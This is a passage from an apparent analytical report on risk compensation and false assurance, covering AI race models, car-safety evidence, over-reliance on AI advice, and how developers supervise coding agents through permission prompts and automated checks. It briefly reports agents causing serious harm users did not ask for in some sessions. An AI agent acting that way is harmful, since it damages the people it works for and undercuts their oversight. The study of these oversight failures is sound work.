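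Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. If companies can hide their most capable systems until release, each can build a larger lead before the other reacts, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study companies that cannot restart development once they stop. If each can immediately see when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. An audit that reveals what a company is holding back could therefore reduce risk by changing its rival's behaviour, even if it makes no system safer. Faster detection doesn't always help, though, because when trust between the companies is moderate, it can tempt each to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

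### How a weak rule can shift work to another company

The retailer's complaints agent might run on a model that one company created and a second company adapted for customer service. A regulator could set a minimum level of safety for the second company, which is closer to the customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule can make the final product less safe.

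In their simplest version, safety is the only quality that earns revenue. The creator first brings the model to safety level β₀, and the adapter then raises it to β₁. If the creator receives a share δ of the revenue, their payoffs are

creator = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

adapter = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each company. Costs rise with the square of the work, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Either company can also walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

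With r = 2, an equal split and both cost coefficients at 0.5, each company earns 1 for every unit of final safety and pays half the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, the creator and the adapter each add safety until adding more would cost more than it earns, so each contributes one unit. Final safety is 2.0, and each company's payoff is 1.5.

Now a regulator requires the adapter to reach a safety level of at least 1.8. If the creator contributes nothing, the adapter has to reach that level alone. This costs it 1.62 out of revenue of 1.8, but the remaining 0.18 is still better than walking away. The creator receives 1.8 at no cost, more than the 1.5 it earned before, so it invests nothing and final safety falls from 2.0 to 1.8. Without the rule, investing nothing would earn the creator only 1.0, because the adapter would stop at a safety level of 1.0.

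Any floor between 1.5 and 2.0 has this effect in the example. A lower floor changes nothing because the creator earns more by contributing its unit than by leaving the adapter to meet the minimum. The table shows the results under other rules.

| Minimum safety level | Creator's contribution | Adapter's contribution | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
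| Adapter 1.8 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Adapter 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 2.38 | 0 |
| Creator 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 1.48 | 1.70 |
| Creator 1.2, adapter 2.4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

A strict rule for the adapter alone raises safety, but the creator contributes only enough to keep the adapter from quitting. Floors for both companies reach the same safety level and leave both better off than without regulation. The companies could not achieve this with a promise alone. If the creator contributed 1.2 and trusted the adapter to do the same, the adapter would earn slightly more by stopping at 1.0, and the creator would end up with 1.48, less than it started with. The law makes the promise credible, so companies may have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

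The example splits revenue equally, but Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split before they invest, which can change the result. With a floor of 1.8 for the adapter, the creator would invest again if its share were below a fifth, and final safety would return to 2.0. The creator would resist such a deal because it would earn less than half of what it gets by doing nothing under an equal split. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, some floor below the unregulated safety level backfires. The range of such floors is wider when the creator's share is larger.

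Laufer and colleagues also study companies that invest in both safety and performance. In an example with one creator and three adapters, a safety floor for the adapters alone makes two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor for the creator prevents this and raises safety without reducing performance. They report that well-placed floors can improve both safety and performance.

In this model, the adapter's safety work replaces the creator's, which is closer to crowding out than to false assurance or increased exposure. Nobody believes the product is safer than it is, and nobody uses it more because of the rule. Requiring the creator to keep up its contribution would fix the problem, but correcting people's beliefs about risk would not.

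### Whether the creator can really stop investing

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about regulation. Tsoy models one AI provider that supplies several competing companies, which lose money when the AI gives bad advice or produces offensive text. Requiring these companies to meet a minimum safety level never reduces anyone's investment in safety and may lead the provider to invest more, so the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found does not occur.

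Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's simple cost formula and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining over fees. The timing of the bargain probably also matters a good deal. Laufer and colleagues have the companies agree on a revenue split before anyone does safety work, so the creator's share is secure even if it does none. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. Customers who have to do a lot of safety work themselves will pay less for access, so a provider that neglects safety earns less. Which model fits better should therefore depend on real contracts, especially on whether a provider can charge more for a safer model.

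Effort still shifts between companies in Tsoy's model. If a customer wants a total of 100 units of safety work and the provider has done 30, the customer does 70. If an audit then makes the provider do 50, the customer does only 50, and the total stays at 100. The audit raises the total only if it pushes the provider's contribution above 100, the total the customer would have reached anyway. An evaluator who looked only at the provider would report a large improvement even though users of the finished product would see no benefit.

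Tsoy's results apply to ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks, and assume perfect enforcement. Very strict rules can cause the provider to leave the market or companies to stop using its AI. Accidents in the model rise in proportion to use, so investing more in safety does not necessarily reduce the number of accidents.

### How people behaved in an experimental AI race

All of these models assume that decision-makers calculate their best move, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play competing technology companies, and analysed the decisions of 338 people in 172 pairs.

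In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player who got furthest won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development.

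If both players chose unsafe development throughout a nine-round race, each could expect to keep about 27 units with a 60% maximum but only about 7 with a 90% maximum. Yet Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often the two groups chose unsafe development. Participants' risk attitudes, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. When a participant had just played safe and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose unsafe development next. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. This tendency fits a second result from Stafford and colleagues, who found that a state that is behind but can still win can be more reckless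 than one that has drawn level.

The results are hard to reconcile with a simple risk thermostat of the kind Wilde proposed. To keep the same chance of a setback as participants facing the 60% maximum, those facing the 90% maximum would have had to choose unsafe development a third less often. They chose it about as often, so they ran roughly one and a half times the risk. A defender of Wilde could argue that an opponent's unsafe move raises the amount of risk a player will accept. That is possible, but if the accepted level changes whenever a rival acts, the theory is of little use for predicting a safeguard's effect.

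People did respond somewhat to risk. The most common rate of unsafe play was lower in the group with the 90% maximum, and a theoretical model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to the data also predicts a larger contrast between the 10% group and the other two. Finding no significant difference does not rule out a modest response. The 10% group was added after the original plan, and the findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analyses, so these results need confirmation in a new sample.

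The experiment is better evidence of how people react to a competitor than of how a company would respond to a safeguard. Participants knew the exact odds and risked only their own winnings, while an AI company must estimate its risks and can harm people outside the race. They also played for only a few minutes, without engineers, lawyers or a board to consult. The response to rivals is still worth testing in companies, especially since some frontier safety frameworks let a developer reconsider its safeguards after a rival's release. But every participant had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk they would have taken alone.

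## What drivers, patients and users of AI do when they feel protected

Researchers have measured risk compensation mostly in individuals, and most often in drivers, because governments count crashes carefully and new safety rules start on known dates. It is still hard to measure, because researchers have to estimate how much safer people would have been if nobody had changed their behaviour. Much of the dispute about car safety has been over that estimate.

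### Car safety rules and seat-belt laws

In the 1960s, the US government began requiring carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. Peltzman used data from the years before regulation to predict how many people would have died without it, allowing for income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, and compared his prediction with actual deaths up to 1972. As Vrolix recounts in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), he concluded that the rules had not reduced the death rate, that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that crashes that damaged property had increased. That would be an offset of about 100%, but Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase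 in driver risk-taking".

If Peltzman's prediction was too low, effective rules would look useless. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman's model mixed regulated cars with motorcycles and relied on poor proxies. Once Robertson corrected for this, the rules appeared to have saved lives. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, reviewers rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

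Seat-belt laws are a cleaner test, because each law changed one thing on one date. Studies summarised by Vrolix found that a belt reduces a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40–50%. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983. Harvey and Durbin analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and found that the law reduced casualties among car drivers by 23%. Deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, although Harvey and Durbin warned that something other than the law might explain the increase.

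William Evans and John Graham found a similar pattern in all 50 American states between 1975 and 1987. Belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. This was close to what engineers had predicted, so Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Compensation in these states is puzzling because weak enforcement should persuade fewer drivers to buckle up, so fewer of them should have felt better protected.

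The results also depend on the method. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. But in later work on belt laws in New Zealand and the United States, Garbacz found more deaths among people outside cars. By contrast, in a large American study in 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no evidence that higher belt use significantly affected how people drove, and concluded that the laws clearly saved lives.

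Death counts measure driving behaviour only indirectly, so some researchers watched drivers instead. When Newfoundland began enforcing a belt law, belt use there rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers measured speed, following distance, turns in front of oncoming traffic and stopping at amber lights in both provinces. The only difference they found was that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation would produce.

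ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment with a different result. When researchers asked people who habitually refused seat belts to wear one, these drivers went faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. The two findings are compatible. The Dutch researchers chose drivers who had been refusing protection, and these may be unusually willing to take risks. The Newfoundland law applied to everyone, so a few drivers could have sped up without noticeably changing the average. Similarly, companies' average response to AI governance could be small even if a few aggressive ones compensate a great deal.

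### Why brakes produce more compensation than airbags

Anti-lock brakes let a driver keep steering during an emergency stop. A taxi company in Munich had them in part of its fleet and ordinary brakes in otherwise identical cars. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often than the others. Wilde concluded that their drivers had taken more risks because they expected the brakes to protect them. In studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany, drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to go faster, follow more closely and brake later, which supports this explanation.

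The overall crash rate can hide different effects, though. Later research linked anti-lock brakes to 18% fewer collisions between vehicles and 35% more crashes in which a car left the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash. Buyers who choose safer motorcycles may also ride more carefully, so the brakes may not explain the whole difference.

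Vrolix reports several studies that found more compensation for devices that prevent crashes, such as better brakes, than for devices that reduce injuries, such as airbags. A likely reason is that drivers feel better brakes at every junction and quickly learn how much later they can brake, while most never feel their airbag work. Elvik adds that people compensate more when they had already changed their behaviour because of the danger. For example, drivers who slow down for a narrow road will speed up again when engineers widen it. Slowing down for the narrow road corresponds to restraint in Trammell's model.

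Compensation should also be greater when extra risk earns a reward, as in motor racing. The economists Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer.

People can also become less careful when no one has added any protection. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, motor insurance claims immediately fell by 40%. Claims returned to normal within about six weeks, and deaths within around two years. Wilde saw this as support for homeostasis. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people take extra care in an unfamiliar situation until they learn how to handle it. The evidence on people getting used to AI is ambiguous in the same way.

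### Helmets, masks and HIV prevention

Researchers studied risk compensation unusually often during the COVID-19 pandemic, because some health officials feared that masks would make people careless. In a 2020 BMJ article, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau reviewed the evidence from earlier health measures and found no support for the idea that masks led people to wash their hands less.

Other behaviour did sometimes change. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to compare American states and counties that introduced mask orders on different dates. People under an order spent 11–24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more often. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood nearer to someone in a mask, but that compensation was partial at best. A Dutch study,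 *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, found no evidence of compensation.

These studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A person may wash their hands just as often and still go back to a restaurant. The American result also doesn't show that masks failed. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the orders raised or lowered transmission overall, since more people were going out but more of them were wearing masks.

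The evidence on cycle helmets is also mixed. In one experiment, adults who were used to a helmet rode more slowly without it, while the speed of people who rarely wore one didn't change. The Dutch mask researchers consider the general link between helmets and risky riding unreliable. A helmet may also change how other people behave. In an English study of 2,500 overtaking vehicles, drivers left a cyclist about 8.5 centimetres less room when he wore a helmet. Critics of that study replied that the gap was usually still more than a metre, so the difference hardly affected safety. A company's customers could similarly check an AI system's answers less carefully once they know it has passed an audit.

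Researchers who combined 15 studies of circumcision, which reduces some men's risk of HIV infection, found that circumcised men who have sex with men were no more likely to skip condoms or have several partners. The evidence on condoms is more disputed, and some researchers have argued that they encourage riskier sex. If vaccinated people take fewer precautions, they can put others at risk. As *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19* points out, they could still pass on the virus even when they had escaped severe illness themselves.

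### The case against risk compensation

Critics of the theory accept that people respond to danger but reject the claim that safety measures therefore achieve nothing. Barry Pless, a paediatrician who edited the journal *Injury Prevention*, concluded in a 2016 review that compensation happens in some circumstances but that homeostasis has little or no support. Annual US road deaths per capita fell by more than half between the start of regulation in the 1960s and 2012. If the death rate depended only on how much risk people accept, Americans must have become far more cautious, and Wilde's supporters would need separate evidence that they did.

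Risk homeostasis theory is hard to test because its supporters can explain away contrary results. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, repeats this objection from Elvik. If accidents stay the same after a safety measure, supporters can say that people kept to their target level of risk, and if accidents fall, they can say that the target must have changed. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, finds that the models have not been verified and apparently cannot be. Risk compensation is easier to test because it requires only that some behaviour becomes riskier. Where researchers have found it, it has usually cancelled less than half of a measure's direct benefit.

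Critics also object to the political use of risk compensation as an argument against safety measures. Opponents of safety equipment on trains used it in the nineteenth century, and opponents of seat-belt and motorcycle-helmet laws used it later. The Dutch mask researchers suggest that fear of compensation may have delayed protective measures during the pandemic. If compensation offsets only 10% of a safeguard's benefit, people who reject the safeguard for that reason lose the other 90%. A company could make the same mistake by refusing to test its AI for fear that the tests will make managers overconfident.

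This is a good reason to demand evidence of compensation before opposing a safeguard, but it doesn't establish that compensation will be small in AI. Most of the reassuring studies are about people who gained little from extra risk and could be injured themselves. A company deciding on a release may gain more from the risk and be less exposed to the harm.

### When compensation is likely, and how this applies to an AI release

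Hedlund tried to settle when compensation should be expected. He proposed four conditions, and argued that people are unlikely to compensate if any one of them is missing:

- People notice the safety measure.
- It affects them, either physically or by changing how they feel about the risk.
- They have a motive to change their behaviour.
- They are free to change it.

A driver may never notice a stronger car door, but the managers of the retailer with the complaints agent know about their AI review board because they set it up. They may not notice everything else that makes the agent safer. If the model's supplier improves a filter without telling them, they have no reason to respond.

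The second condition depends on what the board does. Signing off on a release may greatly change how managers see the risk, and may also reassure them that any blame will fall on the board, while a policy that nobody reads will hardly change their view. Making managers personally responsible for each mistake could instead make them more careful.

Managers usually also have a motive to give an agent more independence, because it then handles more complaints at lower cost. A limit on useful work weakens this motive and competition strengthens it, as models of how AI developers behave predict.

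Freedom is the condition that governance can change most directly. Drivers have a lot of it because police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A manager who can open the customer database with one click also has a lot of it. If the manager first needs approval from someone outside the sales team whose bonus doesn't depend on the decision, the manager can feel much safer without being able to act on that feeling.

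Hedlund's conditions therefore suggest that risk compensation is fairly likely in an AI release. This is an extrapolation from road users, and the conditions don't predict how large the offset will be. The difference between brakes and airbags also suggests that managers will respond more to a safeguard whose benefits they see every day, such as a filter that catches bad refunds, than to an emergency plan they have never used.

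### Drivers who hand over part of the driving

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. It's closer to an AI agent than a seat belt is, because the driver delegates work to it and has to decide how closely to supervise it.

Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed a small group of volunteers who borrowed cars with these systems. After a month with a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to look disengaged as they had been at the start. They had learned, correctly, that the system usually worked, but this taught them little about the unusual situations in which they would need to intervene. They were not compensating for a new safeguard, because the car had none.

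An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in 2020 comes closer to a test of false assurance. Singer and Jenness introduced the same partial automation system to one group of drivers as "AutonoDrive", with training that emphasised its abilities, and to another as "DriveAssist", with training that emphasised its limits. Drivers in the first group were more likely to overestimate what the car could do, a difference that came from the name and the training. A test of governance would also have to vary whether people believed that someone had audited the system.

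### Trust and over-reliance on AI advice

In research on AI, over-reliance means accepting wrong output or delegating work that a system can't do well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. People may rely on AI without trusting it much, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Over-reliance therefore counts as risk compensation only if people rely on a system more because of some protection.

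In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave 20 doctors a series of 30 cases and a simulated AI assistant. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant. When the assistant wrongly disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, doctors with high trust switched to the wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. But doctors with low trust rejected the assistant's correct advice 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

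The assistant's accuracy stayed the same as trust rose and fell, so a doctor could become too trusting after a lucky run of correct answers, which is ordinary learning from too few cases. The result is also a correlation, since Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign doctors to a level of trust, and some doctors may be more trusting in general.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested something like a placebo safeguard. In a separate task, ordinary people answered science questions with AI advice. When their trust was low, some of them saw a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no additional work. The message did not noticeably improve their use of the advice. Apparent effort is a weak form of reassurance, so an official approval might have had more effect. When trust was high, people over-relied on the advice less if they had to wait ten seconds before accepting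 it, or if they saw a short explanation of why the AI might be wrong. A safeguard can therefore make people more careful if it draws their attention to a possible mistake.

Making people approve each stage doesn't guarantee that attention. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for reviewing research papers and required users to approve its work at three points. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 35% of the 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. The checkpoints may have created some of this trust, but the study had no comparison group without them, and participants who expected the tool to save them more time also tended to trust it more.

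### How programmers supervise AI as they gain experience

Programming is the best-studied case, because software developers adopted AI agents early and their work leaves detailed records. In an experiment that Perry and colleagues at Stanford released in 2022, 47 people completed security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. People who worry about false assurance fear this pattern, although the confidence here came from a productivity tool, not a safeguard.

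The assistant in that experiment is long out of date and only suggested code, while current agents can complete whole tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real programming sessions and counted new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of added code. There were 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves, 0.15 when they shared the work with an agent and 0.47 when they left all the writing to it. Agents also helped fix old weaknesses. After subtracting fixes, the net increase was 0.08 for people alone, 0.07 for shared work and 0.39 for full delegation.

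The large difference is therefore between sharing the work and handing it over. Users who handed it over weren't completely passive, since people objected to or corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts in all modes. They may also have chosen full delegation for different projects, such as quick prototypes, where they cared less about security. The counts don't measure whether they felt safe.

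*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how supervision of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, changes as users gain experience. The agent normally asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

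Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but approving everything automatically also leaves users more actions to interrupt. The figures can also be explained without risk compensation. Users may have learned that the agent works, or discovered a setting they had wanted all along. Those still using it after 750 sessions may also have been more enthusiastic from the beginning.

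Experience can justify some of this extra freedom, but it's a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a user has seen no serious accident in 750 sessions. If the risk is the same in every session and sessions are independent, the user can be 95% confident only that the chance of a serious accident is below about 0.4% per session. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day could therefore have up to four serious accidents daily, on average. Even if an agent rarely makes small mistakes, managers don't know from that whether they can safely give it access to customer records.

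### Whether safeguards lead programmers to give agents more freedom

If developers compensate for safeguards by taking more risks, those who use safeguards should give their agents more autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and tested this relationship for 110 combinations of a safeguard and a type of work. In none of them was using the safeguard significantly related to giving agents more autonomy. This is evidence against strong compensation among these developers, though the survey relied on self-reports and could easily have missed a small effect.

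The developers' wishes differed from their reported habits. Asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, they wanted agents to be more reliable, and more than half of their answers also called for firm limits on agents, visible actions or actions that people could undo. In effect, many developers said they would compensate if the safeguards were good enough. Reversibility limits the damage from a mistake, as an airbag does. Drivers respond less to such measures, but that finding may not apply to programmers, who use the undo function every day.

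Wu and colleagues also found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Checking the code does not seem to have made careful reviewers feel free to relax about the actions, since they were no more likely than other developers to approve them unchecked.

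Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers may learn about these problems because they give agents more freedom, so the survey can't establish that awareness makes them careless.

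Approval can also become a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, which partly explains the high figure. To test whether people were paying attention, a research company hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had little to lose, but a manager who relies on employees to approve every action may have much less protection than it seems.

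Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It also lets an agent work longer without a person, and teams that adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes for review. This safeguard both reduces the rate of failure and increases exposure.

The testers let through 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while auto mode would have let through 116. If a company using auto mode produced 25% more work and met 25% more dangerous commands, 145 would get through. The extra work would offset (145 − 116) ÷ (910 − 116), or about 4%, of the reduction in dangerous commands let through. Use would have to grow almost eightfold to let through as many as human approval did. This assumes that the commands in the experiment resemble real ones and that failures don't become more serious when agents run unattended for hours. The 25% may also be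 too high, because teams that adopted auto mode early could have been growing faster anyway.

Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But it looked only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so these are not incident rates for ordinary use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer sessions.

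How much auto mode increases risk-taking depends on what people were doing before. About a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off. For those users, auto mode adds a check without giving the agent more freedom, so they have no restraint left to relax. But a developer who used to read every request carefully gives up a real protection in exchange for the automated one, and may then hand the agent work they would previously have done themselves.

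## Compliance regimes outside AI that lowered harm, and ones that only raised confidence

A programmer who lets an AI agent run unattended has at least watched it work. Managers of a large organisation often haven't, so they rely on a certificate, audit report or safety file that somebody else prepared. Organisations outside AI have used such compliance regimes for decades, and researchers have studied the outcomes of several. Some reduced injuries or pollution, while others made people more confident without reducing the danger.

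### How a check can create confidence alone

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea of symbolic compliance by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but didn't define exactly what employers had to do, so they wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up complaints procedures. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges gradually came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether employers hired or promoted people any differently. An employer could therefore reduce its risk of losing a lawsuit without protecting its employees any better.

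A complaints procedure can create false confidence even when the people who run it believe in it, as they usually do. They may take a low number of complaints as a sign of success, but few complaints can mean either that managers treat people well or that nobody expects complaining to help.

Safety engineers have a related concept called probative blindness. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, distinguish between making a system safer, finding out how safe it is, and demonstrating its safety to others. Regulators usually assume that an activity that can demonstrate safety would also have revealed danger. Probative blindness occurs when it would not have, and Rae and Alexander write that the activity then gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides".

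Suppose a retailer's review board thinks there is an 80% chance that its AI agent is safe enough to issue refunds. It orders a test that 95% of safe agents and 20% of unsafe ones would pass. If the agent passes, the board should raise its estimate to 95%. But if 90% of unsafe agents would also pass, the estimate should rise only to 81%, even though the test report might look the same.

### Tests that could hardly fail

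Rae and Alexander searched the official reports on four major failures for activities of this kind. One case was Boeing's 787 airliner, which had two battery failures in January 2013, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer had driven a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others or start a fire. This conclusion influenced the design of the battery's enclosure and a risk assessment that, according to Rae and Alexander, put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours. Two failures so early would have been very unlikely even if the risk were a thousand times higher. The manufacturer also scanned every finished battery for defects, but investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show them.

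People can also explain away a test that detects a problem. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, which killed 11 people, the crew tested a cement barrier in the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the cement had sealed the well, the pressure would have stayed low, but it rose again after each of three attempts. The crew attributed the rise to fluid pressing on the pipe from outside. They then measured the pressure in a different pipe, found it steady and accepted this as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

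NASA made the same kind of mistake in a statistical estimate. Before the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, a report gave a 99% probability that the external fuel tank would not shed foam from a particular area. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights with no foam loss. After a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003, a review put the chance of foam loss from that area at about 10%.

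In Australia, risk workshops made officials less aware of a danger. At a meeting in February 2009 about a new home insulation programme, industry representatives warned officials about poor training and the danger of electrocution. The workshops that followed played down training and workplace safety, and the final risk register omitted both. Four installers died within a year. Auditors inspected fewer than 1% of the early installations, mainly to look for fraud.

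These histories explain how checks go wrong but not how often. Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which mistaken beliefs about safety already seemed important, and nobody investigates a useless test if no accident follows. They also had to infer people's beliefs from their actions, assuming that nobody was knowingly reckless.

### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft received one in the early 2000s. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry,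 attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft the crew could not reach.

The inquiry's report, the Nimrod Review of 2009, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The actual safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* recounts. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The inquiry described the result as essentially a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces. It also found that BAE Systems had presented its work as complete while leaving more than 40% of the hazards open.

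Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety only under the conditions of those years. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, the text of another speech by the head of the inquiry, describes how those conditions changed. From the late 1990s the RAF used the Nimrod more heavily, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft were ageing and harder to maintain, and the ministry kept postponing their retirement. The safety case was supposed to examine these changes, but its producers started from the old record and so had little chance of finding anything that would contradict it.

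### Websites that paid for a privacy seal

In the 2000s a website could pay an organisation called TRUSTe for a seal that vouched for its privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software signed up at each site with a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs on offer and scanned them for spyware.

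SiteAdvisor's tests classed 5.4% of the certified sites (50 of 924) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 popular sites without the seal. Benjamin Edelman shows that a certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy firms obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. Here, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a customer who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal.

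He calls this adverse selection, meaning that the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. A seal makes a site look respectable, which helps a sender of junk mail much more than a famous retailer. A strict certifier would turn the bad applicants away, but TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and lost that fee whenever it refused one. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. None of the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003 led it to require a change, carry out an on-site audit or withdraw a seal, and it had withdrawn two seals in ten years.

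More complicated websites might both want a seal and have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Certified sites still did worse. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. However, a change to the wording of a privacy policy would count, and neither figure measures how certified sites behaved. A better objection is that the seal didn't cover much of what SiteAdvisor tested. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of generally good conduct, which is plausible, but he also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His doubts about enforcement gained support in 2014, when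 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled the case.

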